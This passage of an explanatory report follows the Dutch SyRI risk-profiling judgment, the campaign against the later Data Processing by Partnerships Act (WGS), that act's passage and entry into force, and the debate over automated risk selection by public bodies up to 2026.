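The other reason was the amount of data, together with the lack of independent control. Each participating body judged for itself whether it needed to supply its files, and no outsider assessed beforehand how combining the files would affect people's privacy. A national steering group advised the minister, but its advice was not binding and its members represented organisations with an interest in catching fraud.

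The court objected to secrecy "without further legal safeguards to compensate", but it did not forbid secret risk models altogether or consider risk profiling by supervisory authorities unlawful in itself. A new law with independent prior review might therefore pass the same test, even if the state kept some indicators secret.

The court made no finding on discrimination. It saw a real risk that SyRI would make biased connections, for example with low income or a migration background, but neither the legislation nor the state gave it a way to check whether the safeguards were adequate. It also did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision of the kind the GDPR prohibits, but it held that a report had a significant effect on a person's private life, which counted against the state in the proportionality test.

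The court also did not rule on Wisman's first legal objection, which concerned foreseeability. Following the European Court's approach in *Marper*, it found that it did not need to decide whether the rules were clear enough because the legislation failed on proportionality. It had already declined to treat the case law on intercepted communications as a direct guide, which weakened the comparison in the summons.

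### How large a victory

Hendrickx and Wisman called the outcome a "landslide victory", and it was close to one. The coalition had told the court that its main aim was to have the SyRI legislation declared not binding, and the court declared the provisions on SyRI not binding with immediate effect. Formally the declaration covered only four organisations and the people whose interests they represented, but Privacy First represented everyone in the Netherlands.

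The description fits the rest of the judgment less well. The court refused to order the state to publish the risk models of two projects or to destroy all the data it had collected for SyRI. It left in force the general provision that allowed public bodies to exchange data to fight fraud. It also declared three claimants inadmissible: the Landelijke Cliëntenraad, which had no legal personality, and the two writers, who had not shown a concrete connection between their lives and SyRI. The published judgment omits the writers' names, but Piratenpartij's *SyRI naar de prullenbak verwezen*, an account from the courtroom, identifies them as Februari and Wieringa.

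Hendrickx and Wisman also read the judgment a little generously. They wrote that it echoed the European Court's demand for clear and detailed data protection rules, and that SyRI's rules were "anything but detailed". That is close to the foreseeability argument, on which the court had not ruled. Their emphasis on people's ability to defend themselves is better supported, because this was central to the court's reasoning. That reasoning also gives some support to Wisman's claim that the rule of law was the larger issue, since the legislation failed mainly because nobody could check how the state used its power.

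On the day of the ruling, Buitenweg asked in the Tweede Kamer for a letter from the minister and a debate. On 23 April 2020 the state secretary for social affairs, Tamara van Ark, announced that the state would not appeal. She wrote to parliament that she had decided this after consulting her cabinet colleagues, as quoted in Platform Burgerrechten's *Behandeling wetsvoorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking Samenwerkingsverbanden* (2020). The judgment became final without a higher court considering foreseeability, discrimination or automated decisions. Van Ark also wanted to keep exploring risk models in social security, as Hendrickx and Wisman reported the same day, and the judgment did not prevent this.

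## Campaigns and research after the judgment, 2020 to 2026

On 24 April 2020, the day after Van Ark announced that the state would not appeal, the government sent parliament a bill for a broader data-sharing law. The *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (WGS), or Data Processing by Partnerships Act, would let public bodies and companies pool data about people, mainly to fight serious crime. The coalition that had won the SyRI case called the bill "Super SyRI" and campaigned against it for four years, with Wisman as one of its spokespeople. Parliament passed the bill in 2024.

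### What the WGS allows

The act covers four partnerships, all of them older than the act itself. The Government of the Netherlands (2024), in *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act*, describes their work:

- The Financial Expertise Centre protects the integrity of the financial sector and tries to reduce illicit flows of money.
- iCOV, an "infobox" on criminal and unexplained assets, writes reports that help to trace hidden wealth.
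- The Regional Information and Expertise Centres fight organised crime.
- The Care and Safety Houses handle problems that cross the boundaries between criminal justice, care and local government, such as domestic violence and youth crime.

Under the *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024), as published in the Staatsblad, a participant in a partnership can start joint work with a "signal", a notice that someone's behaviour or situation may call for it. Participants must supply the designated categories of data that the partnership needs, unless they see weighty reasons not to. This obligation overrides many legal duties of confidentiality. The participants analyse the data together. They pass the results, which may be no more than a first suspicion, to those who need them for a public task, or to companies that need them for a legitimate interest or legal duty that fits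 the partnership's aim.

The act gives no public body new powers to punish anyone, but the coalition was concerned that participants would combine the powers they already had. One can block a bank account while another refuses a licence and a third sends inspectors. In a response from about April 2023 to the draft decree under the act, Platform Burgerrechten quoted a coordinator whom a master's student had interviewed in 2018. The coordinator said the tax administration might pursue a business owner it considered a "small fish" to help the municipality get rid of that person. This is only one interview, but it illustrates what the coalition meant by coordinated "interventions".

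The act went further than SyRI in some respects and offered more protection in others:

| | SyRI | WGS |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Public bodies | Public bodies and, in some partnerships, companies |
| Data | Seventeen categories, mostly from government files | Categories designated for each partnership, including data about crimes |
| Selection rules | Secret | Partnerships must explain the patterns and indicators in automated analysis to the public |
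| Storage | Risk reports for up to two years | Personal data for up to five years, with exceptions |
| Control | A steering group of interested organisations, with no binding say | A committee set up by the participants, and audits that go to the data protection authority |

The act also prohibits algorithms whose results nobody can trace and check, and requires a person to review the result of an automated analysis before it leaves the partnership. These rules address the secrecy the court criticized in SyRI. They do less about the court's other complaint, the lack of independent control beforehand, because the participants appoint the committee that judges whether their own processing is lawful.

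### The objections, 2018 to 2022

Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten first objected in September 2018, when the government consulted the public on an early draft that named no partnerships but would have let ministers create them by decree for almost any important public aim. In its response, the Platform argued that a partnership interferes with private life three times: when a participant hands over data, when the partnership combines the data into a profile, and when the results go to participants who never had access to the original data. One of its examples was the smart meter, a subject of Wisman's doctorate, so Wisman may well have helped write the response, although no author is listed.

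The strongest objection was that the draft conflicted with Article 10 of the Dutch Constitution, which requires an act of parliament for limits on privacy. The draft left the essential choices to ministers. The drafters argued that the GDPR, as EU law, took precedence and did not require such an act. The Platform replied that the GDPR only allows a member state to create a legal basis for data processing and does not exempt it from its own constitution. The data protection authority and the Council of State also concluded in their first opinions that the framework conflicted with Article 10.

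On foreseeability, the Platform argued that a citizen must be able to ask "Why me?" and find the answer in the law. It said this was impossible under a draft that did not specify the participants, the data or the method.

The bill that reached parliament in April 2020 kept the framework and added the four partnerships. In a letter to the cabinet on 25 May, Platform Burgerrechten and its allies complained that the public had had no chance to comment on the partnerships and that both official advisers had given their opinions before seeing them. The coalition wanted a separate bill for each partnership. The government later said it had included the four because its advisers wanted concrete partnerships regulated in the act. This addressed the constitutional point but not the complaint about the lack of public consultation.

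Wisman's personal statements were sharper than the joint letter. In Privacy First's *SyRI coalition exhorts cabinet*, a machine translation of a Dutch article from that month, Wisman said all personal data would become "fair game for mass surveillance". This was a reasonable fear about the framework, which set few limits on the data, but too broad a description of the four partnerships, for which the bill listed the categories of data. Wisman also called the SyRI ruling "a line in the sand" that the government was about to bulldoze. Privacy First attributes the same words to the coalition elsewhere in the article, so they were probably an agreed campaign line.

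The letters relied heavily on the childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch tax administration had wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and reclaimed their childcare benefits, driving many of them into debt. It used secret lists and discriminatory risk selection, and parents who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text.

The Tweede Kamer passed the WGS on 17 December 2020, the day a parliamentary committee published its report on the scandal. Privacy First's *SyRI coalition to Senate* recounts that in January 2021 the coalition told the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, that the bill read like a blueprint for another such scandal. The coalition pointed out that partnerships could exchange suspicions and entire blacklists, and that people would be unable to find out where the information went. The comparison is sound on these points, but it is weaker in explaining what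 ruined the parents, since much of the damage came from rules that the WGS does not change, under which a small mistake could cost a family its whole benefit.

In *Behandeling voorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking door Samenwerkingsverbanden* (2022), the SyRI-coalitie described a pattern in which authorities start a pilot, continue it for years and then ask parliament to legalise it. It argued that SyRI had come about this way and that the four partnerships were following the same route.

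This was partly true. In the 2024 Eerste Kamer debate, recorded in *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden*, Senator Griffioen of the farmers' party BBB said that the partnerships had long been exchanging data without a legal basis. When the military police asked to join iCOV in December 2023, its participants unanimously wanted to admit them without waiting for the act. But Griffioen's claim was too strong. The data protection authority noted in its 2021 opinion on the bill that participants mostly relied on separate laws allowing one body to give data to another. They lacked a law for the partnership as a whole.

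### The government's reply

The justice minister gave two reasons for the bill in *Brief van de Minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2021). Existing laws each covered one sector, which left the partnerships with fragmented, incomplete data and uncertainty about what they could share. The bill would also impose safeguards on work already under way. The minister stressed that the partnerships could not collect new data, only combine what participants already held lawfully.

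The data protection authority accepted that fighting serious crime could justify far-reaching interference with privacy, but still advised the senate to reject the bill as it stood. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021) objected most to the lack of a clear threshold for analysing people. If partnerships could start without objective grounds for suspicion, they might secretly examine the past of almost any citizen, which the authority considered hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence. It had earlier suggested a system like the one for unusual financial transactions, in which an investigation follows a report. The cabinet replied that under the WGS a risk report had to result from the analysis, not prompt it.

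The central disagreement was whether the state needs a reason before it processes data about a particular person. Wisman had argued against SyRI that it does, and the authority now took much the same position. The cabinet wanted to use the data to find that reason. The authority also warned that if a court later found parts of the law unlawful, the police and prosecutors could not use those parts.

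The minister kept the approach but promised ten changes in the decree that would accompany the act. They included a more concrete starting point for processing, a minimum threshold for iCOV's work on criminal and unexplained assets, and earlier deletion of some data. Care and Safety Houses would receive data only about the people closest to the person concerned. Before sharing data with another partnership, a partnership would, as far as possible, first ask only whether the other knew the person.

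The Council of State was more positive, considering the revised bill a clear improvement on current practice and largely in line with the constitutional requirements. But it wanted ministers to create new partnerships by decree only in temporary emergencies. The minister agreed and promised not to bring the framework into force until parliament had amended it. The coalition dismissed "urgency" as a vague notion that would again present parliament with a practice already in place.

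In its 2023 response to the draft decree, the Platform argued that more data protection rules would not repair the law. The decree left each participant to decide whether an exception allowed it to withhold information from the people concerned. Those people would then be unable to use the protections of criminal and administrative law, because they would not know there was anything to challenge. The Platform still wrote that both official advisers considered the WGS unconstitutional, which no longer accurately described the Council of State's position.

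### The vote and the law in force

The SyRI-coalitie made its last appeal on 14 May 2024 in *Behandeling voorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking door Samenwerkingsverbanden*, arguing that the WGS would allow punishment without a criminal court. It enclosed three news stories about people harmed by such information sharing, including a man in Twente whom the authorities had wrongly labelled a drugs suspect. Wisman, whom the letter named as the contact person, said in Privacy First's *'Big Brother law' dangerous recipe for series of new benefits scandals* that the law enabled practices "dangerous and uncontrollable for citizens". He said people would end up on blacklists, often through no fault of their own and without being able to defend themselves.

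"Without being able to defend themselves" describes people's practical position more accurately than their legal one. If a partnership refuses a person's request for access, that person can go to court, as the data protection authority had acknowledged. But this does not help someone who has no reason to suspect that a file exists. The Dutch human rights institute, which had also advised the senate, raised the similar problem that people could not check decisions that drew on a partnership's data.

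The three stories could also support the government's case, because the harm had occurred before the WGS existed and rejecting the bill would not have closed the partnerships. The Eerste Kamer's *Stemming Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024) shows that this divided even sympathetic senators. GroenLinks-PvdA, the combined green and labour group, accepted that the bill improved current practice, but all but one of its members voted against it because they found the safeguards too weak. The liberal party D66 voted in favour after the minister promised that the lawfulness committees could consult outside experts and that a review would follow after a year. BBB thought the law incomplete but considered the fight against crime too urgent to wait.

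The senate passed the bill on 18 June 2024. The governing VVD, the PVV, the Christian parties CDA, ChristenUnie and SGP, and three smaller groups also supported it. Volt, the Socialist Party, the Party for the Animals and Forum voor Democratie voted against. The senators voted by standing or remaining seated, so the record shows how the parties voted but gives no vote count.

Parliament narrowed ministers' power to create new partnerships by decree, which the Platform had objected to since 2018. Under the amending act in the Staatsblad, *wijziging van de Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024), ministers may use this power only if they cannot wait for a statute. They must then send parliament a bill as soon as possible, and withdraw the decree if either chamber rejects the bill. The minister's letter credits the Council of State for this change and does not mention the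 coalition, which had wanted the power removed altogether.

The WGS and its decree took effect on 1 March 2025. Articles adding participants to iCOV and the Financial Expertise Centre came into force the same day, according to Staatsblad (2025). The promised one-year review was therefore due around March 2026. Members of the Tweede Kamer (2025) noted that the first privacy audits would follow after two years and a full evaluation after five, so the first audits are due in 2027.

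### Risk profiling after SyRI

The judgment ended SyRI, but Dutch public bodies continued to use risk profiles. In December 2020 the Centrale Raad van Beroep, the highest court for social security, ruled on a welfare authority's use of them. According to the Platform's 2023 response, the court built on the SyRI judgment and held that the authority had to be open about its profiles, so that judges could check for discrimination, arbitrariness and misuse of power.

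In October 2024, the data protection authority gave public bodies more freedom to select people automatically. It advised that they need no specific law if they use the selection only to decide whether to ask questions or gather information. An official must meaningfully assess the case before anything happens to the person, and the body must meet further conditions. The advice concerned Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means.

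Two state secretaries relied on this advice in July 2025, when they answered written questions from the Socialist member Van Nispen. He asked in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2025) whether many public bodies used risk profiling without a specific law. The state secretaries replied that, as far as they knew, officials always assessed a case before there were consequences. They refused to publish all the profiling algorithms in central government, although they agreed that without openness people could not tell whether profiling had influenced a decision. They pointed instead to a public register that is supposed to include every algorithm with a significant impact, and promised further work on informing people.

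This answer leaves out Article 8 ECHR, under which the court ruled against SyRI even though analysts reviewed its results. A selection method can therefore comply with Article 22 and still violate the right to private life. Fatma Çapkurt made a similar criticism of the authority's advice in the article that prompted Van Nispen's questions. The state secretaries accepted that any interference needs a clear and foreseeable law, but thought the law setting out a public body's task could provide the basis.

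Whether that is enough depends on how intrusive the profiling is. In its consultation response, the Platform had cited a 2017 Supreme Court ruling that a general power can justify a limited interference with privacy, but that compiling a more or less complete picture of part of someone's life requires a specific legal provision. A general power may therefore be enough for a tax office that sorts its own returns, but probably not for an authority that combines files from many sources, as SyRI did. The state secretaries conceded that the rules for automated risk selection had not yet settled.

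### Research and present roles

The four main publications on Wisman's VU Amsterdam staff profile all predate the judgment; the most recent is the 2019 thesis. From June 2024 to November 2025, Wisman worked alongside A. van der Zeeuw as a researcher on a university project led by S. De Conca and N. Huijts, according to the university's research portal. The portal also lists five media contributions between February 2020 and September 2023, three of them in the first half of 2020, when the SyRI judgment and the new bill were in the news.

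The coalition's letter of May 2024 names Wisman as the Platform's chair. In November 2026 the staff profile still listed Wisman as a Platform board member but did not show whether Wisman remained chair.
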